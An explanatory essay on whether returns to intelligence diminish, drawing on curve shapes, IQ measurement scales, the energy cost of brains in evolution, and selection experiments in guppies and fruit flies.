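# Diminishing returns to intelligence for individuals and civilizations

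## What it means for returns to intelligence to diminish

Returns to intelligence are the benefits that a person, a species or a civilization gets from becoming more intelligent. They diminish when each further gain in intelligence brings a smaller benefit than the last. How quickly they diminish, and whether they ever run out, affects how far a civilization would go in improving its own minds or building better artificial ones. In *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick proposed that it would go as far as it could. His "intelligence principle" is that the effort to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". The quotation is from *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the version of the paper that NASA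 reprinted.

Dick used the principle in an argument about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. If technological civilizations usually last more than a thousand years and improve intelligence whenever they can, most of them should by now have moved from biological to artificial minds. Astronomers who listen for creatures like humans would then be looking for a small minority.

Dick bases the principle on the advantages that intelligence brings. He argues that individuals and societies pursue knowledge to get ahead in the world around them, that a larger brain let *Homo sapiens* outcompete the other hominids, and that a society that could raise its intelligence but did not would hold back "at its own peril". These reasons have force only while extra intelligence keeps bringing enough advantage. If each step brings less benefit than the last and takes as much effort or more, a civilization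 could reach a level that it is able to exceed but has little reason to. Whether the principle would still hold then depends on the exact shape of the returns. Dick (2008), in *Don’t expect ET to be like us*, listed several assumptions behind the scenario, including that strong AI (a machine functionally equivalent to a human mind) is possible and that cultural evolution makes long-term progress, but did not list any assumption about how much additional intelligence is worth.

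### A working definition

Dick set the definition of intelligence aside as too hard for the paper. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gathers dozens of attempts, and two ideas recur in them: reaching goals, and doing so in many different settings. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this with a rival definition from Pei Wang, which emphasizes adapting to an environment while having too little knowledge and too few resources.

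Intelligence can be defined here as skill at using information to reach goals across many tasks. The definition includes "using information" because, if intelligence were simply success at reaching goals, more of it would mean more success by definition. Strength, money, luck and a well-stocked laboratory also help people reach their goals. The open question is how large the marginal return to intelligence is, meaning the extra benefit from one more unit of it when those other things stay the same.

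Some definitions of intelligence also count the inputs it needs. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing. By that measure, a chess program that needs a thousand times more computing than another to play equally well is less intelligent. There is a case for this definition, but it makes a change in the input needed look like a change in intelligence. Returns are then very hard to discuss, so it is easier to keep the two separate.

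### Benefit curves and cost curves

A benefit curve shows how some outcome (income, accuracy, wins, discoveries) changes as intelligence rises. A cost curve shows how much energy, time, computing or money it takes to reach a given level of intelligence. People use the phrase "diminishing returns" both when the benefit curve flattens and when the cost curve steepens.

Suppose each doubling of a laboratory's spending, *s*, adds one unit to the ability of its system, so that ability is *x* = log₂ *s*. If the benefit rises in a straight line with ability, *B* = *x*, the return to intelligence is constant. The return to spending still diminishes, because the laboratory has to double its budget for each new unit of benefit. If the benefit instead doubles with each unit of ability, *B* = 2ˣ, it is proportional to spending, even though ability costs as much as before. Someone who sees only spending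 and benefit therefore cannot tell whether diminishing returns to spending come from the rising cost of ability or from diminishing returns to intelligence itself.

Arguments about diminishing returns easily shift between how hard ability is to gain and how useful it is once gained. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which holds that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated, grants that more computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess. It then argues that extra reasoning ability meets diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world domains, and that further training on human knowledge will yield less and less now that AI systems have absorbed most of it. The claims about computing and training concern what it takes to gain ability, while the claim about open-ended domains concerns how useful that ability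 is. All of these claims could be true, but evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other.

More intelligence stops being worth having when its marginal return falls to the cost of one more unit, so the stopping point depends on both the benefit and cost curves. If the benefit is ln *x* and each unit costs 0.1, the marginal return is 1/*x* and the best level is *x* = 10, with a net benefit of about 1.30. The net benefit falls to about 1.00 at *x* = 20 and is negative at *x* = 40. Halving the cost per unit moves the best level from 10 to 20, even though the benefit curve is the same. A brain that runs on scarce food and a computer that runs on cheap electricity could therefore share a benefit curve but have very different best levels of intelligence.

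### Four shapes of benefit curve

For each of four shapes, the table gives a simple formula and the gain from one extra unit of intelligence at a low level and at a higher level.

| Shape | Benefit *B*(*x*) | Marginal return | Gain from *x* = 1 to 2 | Gain from *x* = 9 to 10 | Highest possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *x* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| Logarithmic | ln *x* | 1/*x* | 0.69 | 0.11 | none |
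| Saturating | *x*/(1 + *x*) | 1/(1 + *x*)² | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Hump-shaped | *x* − *x*²/12 | 1 − *x*/6 | 0.75 | −0.58 | 3, at *x* = 6 |

Most research on ability and life outcomes assumes a linear relationship, often without testing it. Gladstone and Barrett (2023) criticize studies of personal finance for this in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*. But they also cite a meta-analysis of job performance in which only 5 to 6 per cent of studies found a non-linear relationship with cognitive ability.

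Under the logarithmic shape, returns diminish but the total benefit has no ceiling. Every tenfold increase in *x* adds the same 2.30 to the benefit, however large *x* already is. But a benefit of 10 requires *x* to be about 22,000, and a benefit of 20 requires about 485 million. For anyone with limited resources, a logarithmic curve may therefore be hard to tell from one that has stopped rising.

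The saturating curve has an upper limit, which is what bounded returns means. At *x* = 9 the benefit is already 0.9, and no amount of further intelligence could add more than 0.1. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI systems that revise their own code, compares this to an exam marked out of a hundred, where a student can never gain more than the marks not yet earned. If an endless series of improvements adds up to a finite total, the improvements must shrink towards zero. The paper calls this strict diminishing returns, which slightly overstates what the argument shows. The gains must eventually approach zero, but they need not shrink at every step. For example, a student can learn nothing for a week and then gain twenty marks.

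That gap matters because many bounded processes follow an S-curve, on which gains grow at first and shrink only later. As Ord points out, exponential growth is often the lower part of such a curve. A researcher with data from only that part would correctly report increasing returns but learn little about where the ceiling is. A straight-line trend would also reveal little about the ceiling, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and the range of human ability may be short.

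If the curve is hump-shaped, more intelligence does harm past the peak. Gladstone and Barrett suggest how this could happen in the stock market: people of low ability may stay out and miss the gains, while people of high ability may grow overconfident and trade too much. Their own data come from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which tested children at age 10 and recorded most of the financial outcomes at age 46. Most of the relationships they found run in one direction across the whole range of ability. Credit was the main exception, since people at both the low and high ends of ability had less debt than those in the middle. This curve is a hump in a bad outcome, and people at the low end may have less debt partly because they have less access to credit.

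Some curves rise and then fall because they measure the benefit of intelligence minus the resources it uses. For example, the benefit ln *x* never falls, but ln *x* − 0.1*x* peaks at *x* = 10 and then declines. Similarly, an animal's reproductive success may peak at a middling brain size because a larger brain needs more food, even if better thinking would still help the animal.

### What IQ points measure

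All these shapes depend on measuring *x* in units that mean the same thing at the bottom of the scale and at the top. IQ, the best-known measure of human intelligence, does not have such units. Test makers give a set of mental problems to a large sample of people, rank the results within each age group, and map the ranks onto a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 means doing better than about 84 per cent of one's age group, and 130 better than about 98 per cent.

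People who do well on one kind of mental problem tend to do well on others, and IQ scores predict a good deal about later life. But the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) stresses in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that IQ points are not like inches or litres. Someone who scores 130 is not 30 per cent smarter than someone who scores 100, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136.

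Psychologists disagree about whether IQ is an interval scale or only an ordinal one. Haier classes it as an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues hold in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. Haier's own example fits the ordinal view better, since on an interval scale a three-point difference would stand for the same amount anywhere. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on how to score search engines, illustrates ordinal scales with the European Union's sweetness classes for sparkling wine. Any numbers that keep the classes in order will do, and squaring them all loses nothing, so adding or subtracting them is meaningless.

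### How a change of scale changes the shape

If an outcome grows as *y* = ln *x*, where *x* is a score on some intelligence scale, raising *x* from 1 to 10 adds 2.30 to the outcome. Raising it another nine points, to 19, adds only 0.64, so returns diminish. If the scores are converted to *z* = log₁₀ *x*, people keep the same order and the same outcomes, but *y* = 2.30*z*, which is a straight line, so returns are constant. On a third scale, *w* = √(ln *x*), the relationship is *y* = *w*², and returns increase. If the scale is only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer *x* to *z* or *w*.

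Suppose, for example, that income in a country rises by exactly £1,000 for each IQ point. A person who goes from 100 to 115 gains £15,000 and passes about 34 per cent of the population, while a person who goes from 130 to 145 gains the same amount but passes only about 2 per cent. An accurate graph of income is therefore a straight line when plotted against IQ, but a curve that rises steeply near the top when plotted against percentile rank.

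The same thing happens with measures of AI. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity in what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. That model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Here is what a growing lead over a fixed opponent looks like in three units, ignoring draws:

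| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A program that gains 200 Elo points a year is improving linearly by the first column, exponentially by the second, and hardly at all by the third. Ord objects that papers report chess progress as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when the contrast comes from the choice of unit.

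Reliability behaves similarly. Raising the success rate on a single step from 90 to 99 per cent adds nine points, and raising it again to 99.9 per cent adds less than one. But if every step has to succeed, the longest chain of steps that a system can finish at least half the time grows from about 7 to 69 and then to 693. The last improvement is therefore tiny for a job with one step but enormous for a job with several hundred.

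Relabelling the intelligence axis can change only how sharply the curve appears to bend, because it keeps people in the same order, each with the same outcome. It therefore cannot remove a ceiling on the outcome or turn a hump into a steady rise. In this respect, claims that returns are bounded or turn negative are more robust than the claim that they diminish. Changing how the outcome is measured, however, can remove a ceiling. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the average time between failures can grow without limit.

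Tests can also have ceilings. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated people taking a fixed test and raised their average ability until a quarter of them answered every item correctly. The number of distinct ability estimates in the top fifth fell from 369 to about 43, and using a different scale did not help, because no scale can separate people who gave identical answers. A researcher would find no link between score and success among the perfect scorers, even if ability mattered as much at that level as at any other.

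A claim about the shape of returns therefore needs scales whose units mean something beyond rank order, such as pounds, joules, arithmetic operations or games won. Haier points to one candidate for people, the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to replace test scores with response times in milliseconds on standard tasks. Joules and operations measure what goes into thinking, so a graph of results against operations combines how much intelligence the computing produces with how much that intelligence achieves. Such a graph is fine as long as the claim is about returns to computing.

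### Absolute and relative returns

An absolute return to intelligence doesn't depend on how intelligent others are. A better diagnosis, for example, cures the patient whether or not other doctors have improved too. A relative return comes from being more intelligent than a rival, whatever level they have both reached. In the chess model, a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two are equal and one doubles in strength, that player's chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds. If the other then doubles too, it returns to a half, even though both have used resources to improve.

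*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that when two agents of clearly different intelligence have opposing goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one typically gets its way. There are exceptions, since even a perfect reasoner can lose a game if its opponent starts with a large enough advantage. Still, relative returns to intelligence can stay steep where absolute returns are nearly flat. If two firms already forecast demand almost as well as anyone could, a slightly better forecast does little for their customers. But if every customer buys from the firm with the better forecast, that small difference decides which firm gets the whole market.

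Dick's case for the intelligence principle draws on both kinds of return. Knowledge that gives a society more control over its environment could be valuable even if the society had no rivals. But the hominids lost out to *Homo sapiens* because *Homo sapiens* was smarter, and a society that neglects its intelligence is in danger because others are smarter.

The two kinds are hard to separate in IQ data because an IQ score measures where someone stands among contemporaries. Raw performance on the tests rose by the equivalent of about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, but the average IQ stayed at 100 because test makers kept resetting it. When one person moves up 15 points and gets a better job, part of the gain may be a job that someone else would have had. If everyone moved up together, that part would cancel out, leaving only the gain from what the whole population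 could newly do. A graph of income against IQ does not show how large that remaining gain is.

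## The energy and the years of growth that a large brain costs

Biologists can measure the burden of a brain in absolute units: joules, years of growth and lost offspring. An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts this share of energy at about 8 per cent for monkeys and apes and 3 to 4 per cent for most mammals. An animal with a large brain has to take in more energy or use less for something else.

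### How a body pays for its brain

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, proposed that a smaller gut offset the energy demands of a larger brain in human ancestors. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet resting metabolism per kilogram of body weight seemed to be much the same in both species. Aiello and Wheeler compared a 65-kilogram human with a typical primate of that weight. The human brain was about 850 grams heavier and the gut about 780 grams lighter. Brain tissue uses about 11.2 watts per kilogram and gut tissue about 12.2, so the smaller gut reduced energy use by around 9.5 watts, about as much as the larger brain added. A small gut can support a body only if the food is rich and easy to digest, so the hypothesis links large brains to a better diet, including meat.

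Later data weakened the idea that, as a general rule, smaller guts make energy available for larger brains. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared organ weights across 100 mammal species and, after excluding body fat, found that larger brains did not go with smaller guts. The energy budget may not be fixed either. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (Pontzer, Brown and colleagues, 2016) found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, after adjusting for body size.

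The anthropologists Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik had already proposed a broader account, the expensive-brain framework. A species can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy overall, or by using less on other activities, such as movement, digestion, growth and reproduction. Using less energy in the gut is therefore one of several options. Many large-brained mammals use less on growth and reproduction by maturing late and having few young.

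Slow reproduction can limit brain size even if cleverer animals lead better lives. Suppose that a female ape first gives birth at 15, has a baby every six years and stops at 40. She has about four offspring, two of them daughters, so half of the daughters must survive to breed or the population will shrink. If a larger brain delays her first birth to 20 and lengthens the interval between births to eight years, she has an average of 2.5 offspring, and four in five of her daughters must survive to breed.

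Isler and van Schaik estimated that among apes whose mothers raise their young alone, the highest possible rate of population growth falls as brains get larger and reaches zero at a brain of roughly 700 grams. They called this limit the "gray ceiling". Modern human brains are about twice that size. According to the glossary of CARTA, a centre for research on human origins, the genus *Homo* crossed the ceiling through cooperative breeding, in which other members of the group help a mother feed and carry her young. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, compare this with other possible triggers, including upright walking and a richer diet, and conclude that shared care probably came first. Shared care let mothers have babies closer together even though each child took longer to grow up.

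According to Burkart and colleagues, the narrow birth canal also limits how much the brain can grow before birth, and so does the mother's metabolism, which cannot supply enough energy for much more growth in the womb. A human newborn's brain has about 30 per cent of its adult mass, compared with about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee's. By that measure, humans are born seven months early for an ape, but a model based on body size, brain size and way of life puts the figure at two months.

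These limits apply to brain size, which is only a rough guide to intelligence. Isler and van Schaik note in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that brain size predicts performance well across primate species. The link is much weaker among humans. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24, which means that volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. The extinct human species *Homo naledi* had a brain of only 465 to 610 millilitres, but in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) describe frontal lobes with some human-like features and argue that the species carried its dead deep into dark caves. Other researchers dispute the further claim that it buried them. If better organization can raise ability without adding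 tissue, intelligence can still increase somewhat after brain size reaches its limit.

### The brain's share of a child's energy

The human brain uses the most energy in childhood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined existing PET and MRI scans to calculate the brain's total glucose use from birth to adulthood, then compared it with the body's rate of growth. The PET scans, which follow a tracer similar to glucose, measured how fast brain tissue takes up glucose, and the MRI scans measured the brain's volume.

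At birth, the brain's glucose use was equivalent to 52.5 per cent of resting metabolism in boys and 59.8 per cent in girls. It peaked at 66.3 per cent in boys and 65.0 per cent in girls. As a share of all the energy a child needs in a day, including energy for movement and growth, the peak was about 43 per cent in boys and 44 per cent in girls. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), the brain's share peaks at about age 4 and its absolute glucose use at about 5, when a child's brain uses twice as much as an adult's. Kuzawa attributes the timing to synapses, the connections between brain cells, which are most numerous at around that age. Researchers had previously thought that the share was largest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body.

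As the brain's demand for energy rises after birth, weight gain falls in proportion. Children gain weight most slowly when the brain's share of the body's energy is highest, and their weight gain then speeds up again as that share declines, until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that children grow slowly because the brain leaves too little energy for faster growth.

That is a plausible reading of two average curves, but two things that change with age can mirror each other without one causing the other. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) looked at individual children, using MRI measurements of blood flow as a stand-in for the brain's energy use. In 42 children aged up to 12, blood flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the peak of 5.2 years in the PET data, and body mass index (weight relative to height squared) was lowest at 4.9 years.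 But children with more blood flow than others of their age were no thinner. The sample was small, and body mass index does not distinguish fat from muscle, so the study could have missed a modest trade-off between individuals.

*A model for brain life history evolution* also supports the energy explanation, using a mathematical model in which an individual divides the energy it spends on growth and maintenance between its brain and the rest of its body. The best strategy produces fast growth in infancy, slow growth in childhood and a spurt before adolescence, much as in real children. The brain's energy requirements are therefore enough to produce the human pattern, though they may not be its actual cause.

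The exact height of the peak is less certain than its timing. Researchers convert the PET tracer's signal into glucose use by dividing by a constant. Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, argue that the constant used in the classic measurements of children was too low, which made the children's glucose use look too high. In those data, children's brains took up about 4.1 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, whereas burning glucose completely takes 6. If the whole gap came from the constant, and if the same correction applied to the figures of Kuzawa and colleagues, the peak would fall from 66 to about 45 per cent of resting metabolism, which is still about twice the adult share. However, Aronoff and colleagues estimated glucose use from blood flow, using a ratio from an earlier study, and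 got a peak of 143 grams a day, compared with PET figures of 146 grams for girls and 167 for boys.

At about 3.75 kilocalories per gram, the glucose use measured by PET comes to 550 to 630 kilocalories a day. Other people have to provide that food for years before the child can find much of it alone.

### Animals bred for larger brains or better learning

Comparisons between species cannot isolate the drawbacks of a large brain, because species differ in many other ways. Selection experiments come closer. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues started with three separate populations of guppies, a small tropical fish, with 75 pairs in each. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. They then founded three large-brained lines from the offspring of the parents with the largest brains relative to body length, and three small-brained lines from the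 offspring of those with the smallest.

After two generations of selective breeding, guppies from the large-brained lines had brains 9 per cent larger than those from the small-brained lines, though their adult bodies were the same size. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced fewer offspring. These results fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, at least in guppies.

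To test learning, the researchers fed females beside cards showing either two or four symbols, and later put up the cards without food to see which the fish approached first. Large-brained females chose the correct number more often. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that large-brained fish might have been hungrier, or might already have preferred one of the numbers. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the two groups were equally willing to eat an unfamiliar food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference for either number. Those checks make the alternative explanations less likely, but they do not show how far the advantage extends beyond this task.

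Later tests on the same lines gave mixed results. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. Yet in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, 96 females from the seventh generation had to keep relearning which of two options brought a reward, and brain size did not predict the strategies they used. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, larger brains helped females survive among predators but made no difference to males.

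*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) examines how a fish with a larger brain and a smaller gut balances its energy budget. The large-brained fish did not eat more or digest their food measurably better. Instead, the females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, then caught up by adulthood. Males showed no such delay. A wild guppy that stays small for longer is easier prey, so even a temporary delay could reduce its chance of survival.

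To test whether enlarging one part of the brain is enough, researchers bred another set of guppy lines, selecting over five generations for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. The lines came to differ in this relative size by about 10 per cent. Triki, Fong and colleagues (2022) found that fish with a larger telencephalon were better at holding back an impulsive response (*Artificial mosaic brain evolution of relative telencephalon size improves inhibitory control abilities in the guppy*). Groups of these fish also reached decisions faster when a predator threatened, according to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*. But *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no difference in how shoals moved while exploring an open space. The benefit evidently depends on the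 task, as expected if more brain tissue helps only on tasks that were limited by processing.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies directly for learning. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on and added bitter quinine to one of them. Some hours later they offered both flavours again without the quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so a fly had to remember the bad taste to leave descendants. Mery and Kawecki reported in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002) that learning had clearly improved within 15 generations.

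The improvement came with drawbacks that had no obvious connection to brain size. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), the same researchers raised larvae alongside competitors and found that, when food was short, larvae from the selected lines did worse than larvae from unselected lines. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolss and colleagues found that flies selected for learning had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than others, and that flies selected for long life learned less well.

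In both the flies and the guppies, ability rose within a few generations, so the original populations already had the genetic variants to be cleverer. Those variants had not spread in the wild, presumably because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits. But a laboratory supplies steady food and leaves out most of the dangers and opportunities in which intelligence would help. Aiello, quoted in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, was wary of extending the guppy result to other species and wanted similar work in mammals such as mice.

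### Whether cleverer animals leave more young

If extra intelligence is worth having in the wild, the cleverer members of a species should tend to live longer or have more offspring. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species that tested individual animals and then tracked some measure of their survival or reproduction. Of the 211 relationships the studies reported between test performance and these measures, 149 (71 per cent) were not statistically significant. In 48, animals that did better on the tests survived or reproduced better, and in 14 they did worse.

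Madden and colleagues first planned to combine the sizes of the effects, but decided that the data would not support robust conclusions, so they counted results instead. This method, called vote-counting, treats all non-significant results alike, even though a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that the true correlation between learning and survival is 0.2, and that each study tests 40 animals. Only about 23 per cent of such studies would find a significant result, and the rest would miss the correlation. If 71 per cent of results are not significant, intelligence could therefore be either useless or modestly useful.

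The significant results suggest a modest benefit. If there were no real effects, chance would produce about ten or eleven significant results out of 211, split evenly between good and bad. The actual results were 48 good and 14 bad. But selective publication could also produce an excess of positive results, and there are signs of it. Larger studies were less likely to find an effect, although they should be better at detecting real ones, and more than two-thirds of the significant effects were limited in some way, such as applying to only one sex. Most of the relationships came from birds, and none of the studies measured an animal's total contribution to later generations, which matters because a bird that raises few chicks in one year may make up for it in the next.

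After adjusting for other features of the studies, Madden and colleagues estimated a 43 per cent chance of finding an effect on survival and a 9 per cent chance of finding one on reproduction.

Survival matters a great deal in comparisons between species too. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, start from the finding that when a primate species' relative brain size is one standard deviation larger, females first breed 0.6 standard deviations later and the annual birth rate is 0.5 standard deviations lower, but the maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer. On those figures, a large brain would seem to put a species at risk of dying out. Song and van Schaik suspected that earlier work had overlooked the survival of the young, so they gathered long-term records from wild populations of 18 species.

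Young females in larger-brained species were more likely to survive to breeding age, even though they took longer to reach it. The effect was already visible in the first year of life, before an infant could gain much from its own intelligence. Song and van Schaik think the benefit comes mainly through the parents, who are better at feeding and protecting their young. If so, some of the benefit of a large brain goes to the animal's offspring, and tests that follow only the animal itself will not measure that part.

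The result is suggestive at best because it rests on 18 species. Song and van Schaik also discuss an alternative explanation in which brain size plays no part. An infant that loses its mother often dies, so where young depend on their mothers for a long time, females do better to live safely and breed slowly. That could raise the survival of both mothers and infants, and large brains might just be common in species that live this way.

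### What evolution's stopping point reveals

Scientists have improved the memory of mice by altering a single type of receptor in the brain, which raises the question of why evolution has not already made animals, including people, smarter. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig answer that natural selection balances abilities against one another, so that past a certain point, increasing one ability does more harm than good. They don't claim that the mind is perfect or can't be improved, but they reject the assumption that more memory or focus is always better. They also distinguish trade-offs within a single task from trade-offs between tasks.

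Attention illustrates the first kind. A person who works on one goal for *t* seconds gains *F*(*t*), and needs *T* seconds to switch to another goal. The average gain per second is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), which is highest when the gain from one more second on the current goal has fallen to that average. In Hills and Hertwig's example, *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and *T* = 5, so the best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays for 10 seconds gains 36 per cent less per second. A drug that lengthens attention should therefore help people who switch too soon and hurt people who already switch at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite stimulant trials that fit this pattern, in which people who initially performed poorly improved and people who initially performed well stayed the same or got worse.

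This is good evidence that more focus is not the same as more intelligence, but much weaker evidence that returns to intelligence itself rise and then fall. The example varies the time spent on a goal, and too much time is as bad as too little. If intelligence means skill at reaching goals, it includes choosing how long to spend on each one. A more intelligent mind would stay on a goal for 2.9 seconds in this task and longer in a task that rewarded persistence.

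Trade-offs occur when two abilities draw on the same limited resource. Suppose one ability gets a share *a* of the resource, the other gets 1 − *a*, and total performance is √*a* + √(1 − *a*). Performance is highest when the resource is split equally. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.067 to the first ability but takes 0.075 from the second, so total performance falls. Hills and Hertwig expect losses to exceed gains in the same way for any trait at an evolutionary optimum, and they suggest savants, who combine an exceptional skill with poor performance elsewhere, as a natural example.

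The argument depends on the resource staying fixed. If the total rises from 1 to 1.2, each ability can have 0.6 and both improve. The side effects come from taking the resource away from something else, so they would shrink or vanish for a mind that could have more of it.

A trait can reach its evolutionary optimum, where marginal benefit equals marginal cost, without its benefits levelling off. Suppose that the benefit of brain size *x* is *B* = 10*x* and the cost is *C* = 5*x*². The marginal benefit is always 10, while the marginal cost is 10*x*, so evolution should stop at *x* = 1 purely because of the rising cost. An observer who saw only that brains had stopped growing could not tell this case from one in which benefits had levelled off.

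The same example shows why tests within a species may find so little effect of intelligence. At *x* = 1 the net benefit is 5. An animal with a brain 10 per cent larger or smaller has a net benefit of 4.95, only 1 per cent less. Near an optimum, then, cleverer and duller animals should do about equally well, because the extra costs of a larger brain roughly cancel its extra benefits. This could explain many of the neutral relationships that Madden and colleagues counted, even if the benefits and costs are both steep.

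A better test is to look at what happens when the burden of growing and feeding a large brain falls. Isler and van Schaik suggest that if intelligence is useful to most primates in many ways, then differences in brain size between species may mostly reflect how well each species can avoid that burden. Human ancestors seem to be a dramatic case. Once shared care and richer food had eased the burden, their brains grew far past 700 grams. If enlarging an ape-sized brain had added little benefit, easing the burden should have led to only a small increase. But the benefits may also have risen over the same period, since language and accumulated knowledge give a large brain more to work with. Either way, returns at the level of an ape were evidently large enough to outweigh the burden of a much larger brain.

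### Which of these costs still apply

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) give a rule of thumb for judging proposed human enhancements, which is to ask why evolution has not already produced the change. If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. But they describe three kinds of good answer, and each applies to intelligence.

A large brain is less of a burden now than it used to be. Needing another 100 kilocalories a day was dangerous for people who often went hungry, but it is no problem for people who tend to eat too much. Caesarean sections have also made a baby's large head less dangerous to its mother.

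Another is that evolutionary success differs from what people value. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. The guppies that learned better but had fewer young failed by that standard, but a person might gladly have fewer children in exchange for more understanding, health or enjoyment. The difference is larger for knowledge that others can copy. Someone who invents a better fish trap may raise a few more children because of it, but neighbours who copy the trap also benefit, which does little to spread the inventor's genes. Selection will therefore tend to produce less inventiveness than would be best for the group. A civilization keeps most of what its inventors discover, so the best level of intelligence for it could be well above the level that evolution reached.

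The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce a better brain. It works by small steps, each of which has to be an advantage in itself, and it can take many generations to catch up with a new environment. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix: a smaller one might become inflamed more easily, so selection may preserve an organ that people would be better off without. Evolution could similarly fail to reach a better brain design if every intermediate version worked worse than the current one.

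An artificial mind would avoid most of the constraints that biologists have measured. It has no birth canal to pass through, no mother whose metabolism limits its growth, and no gut competing with it for energy. The gray ceiling does not apply either, because the number of artificial minds does not depend on how often a female can give birth. The biggest difference is in childhood. Every human brain has to grow and learn from the beginning while other people provide food for years, whereas a trained program can be copied in full, so it needs to be trained only once.

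Energy also limits machine intelligence, though much less strictly. The brain's power use peaks in childhood at about 30 watts. A machine drawing that much for a year would use about 260 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as a refrigerator. A single high-end AI chip can draw 700 watts or more, and physics limits how little energy a computation can take. But a data centre can add power and chips for as long as someone will pay for them, whereas a four-year-old cannot eat three times as much to think harder. Machines still have to choose when to stop working on one goal and start on another, as any mind with limited time must, however cheap its energy is.

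## Test scores and success among the most able people

Brain size is only weakly linked to test scores, so more intelligent people do not have brains that use much more energy. Comparing people with each other therefore isolates the benefit of intelligence better than comparing species does.

According to a popular view, higher IQ scores go with higher achievement only up to a threshold. The threshold is usually put at about 120 (Stewart-Williams, *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*), a score that about 9 per cent of people exceed. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name Donald MacKinnon, Joseph Renzulli and Howard Gardner among the psychologists who have suggested some kind of threshold. If this view is right, the marginal return to intelligence falls to zero well inside the human range.

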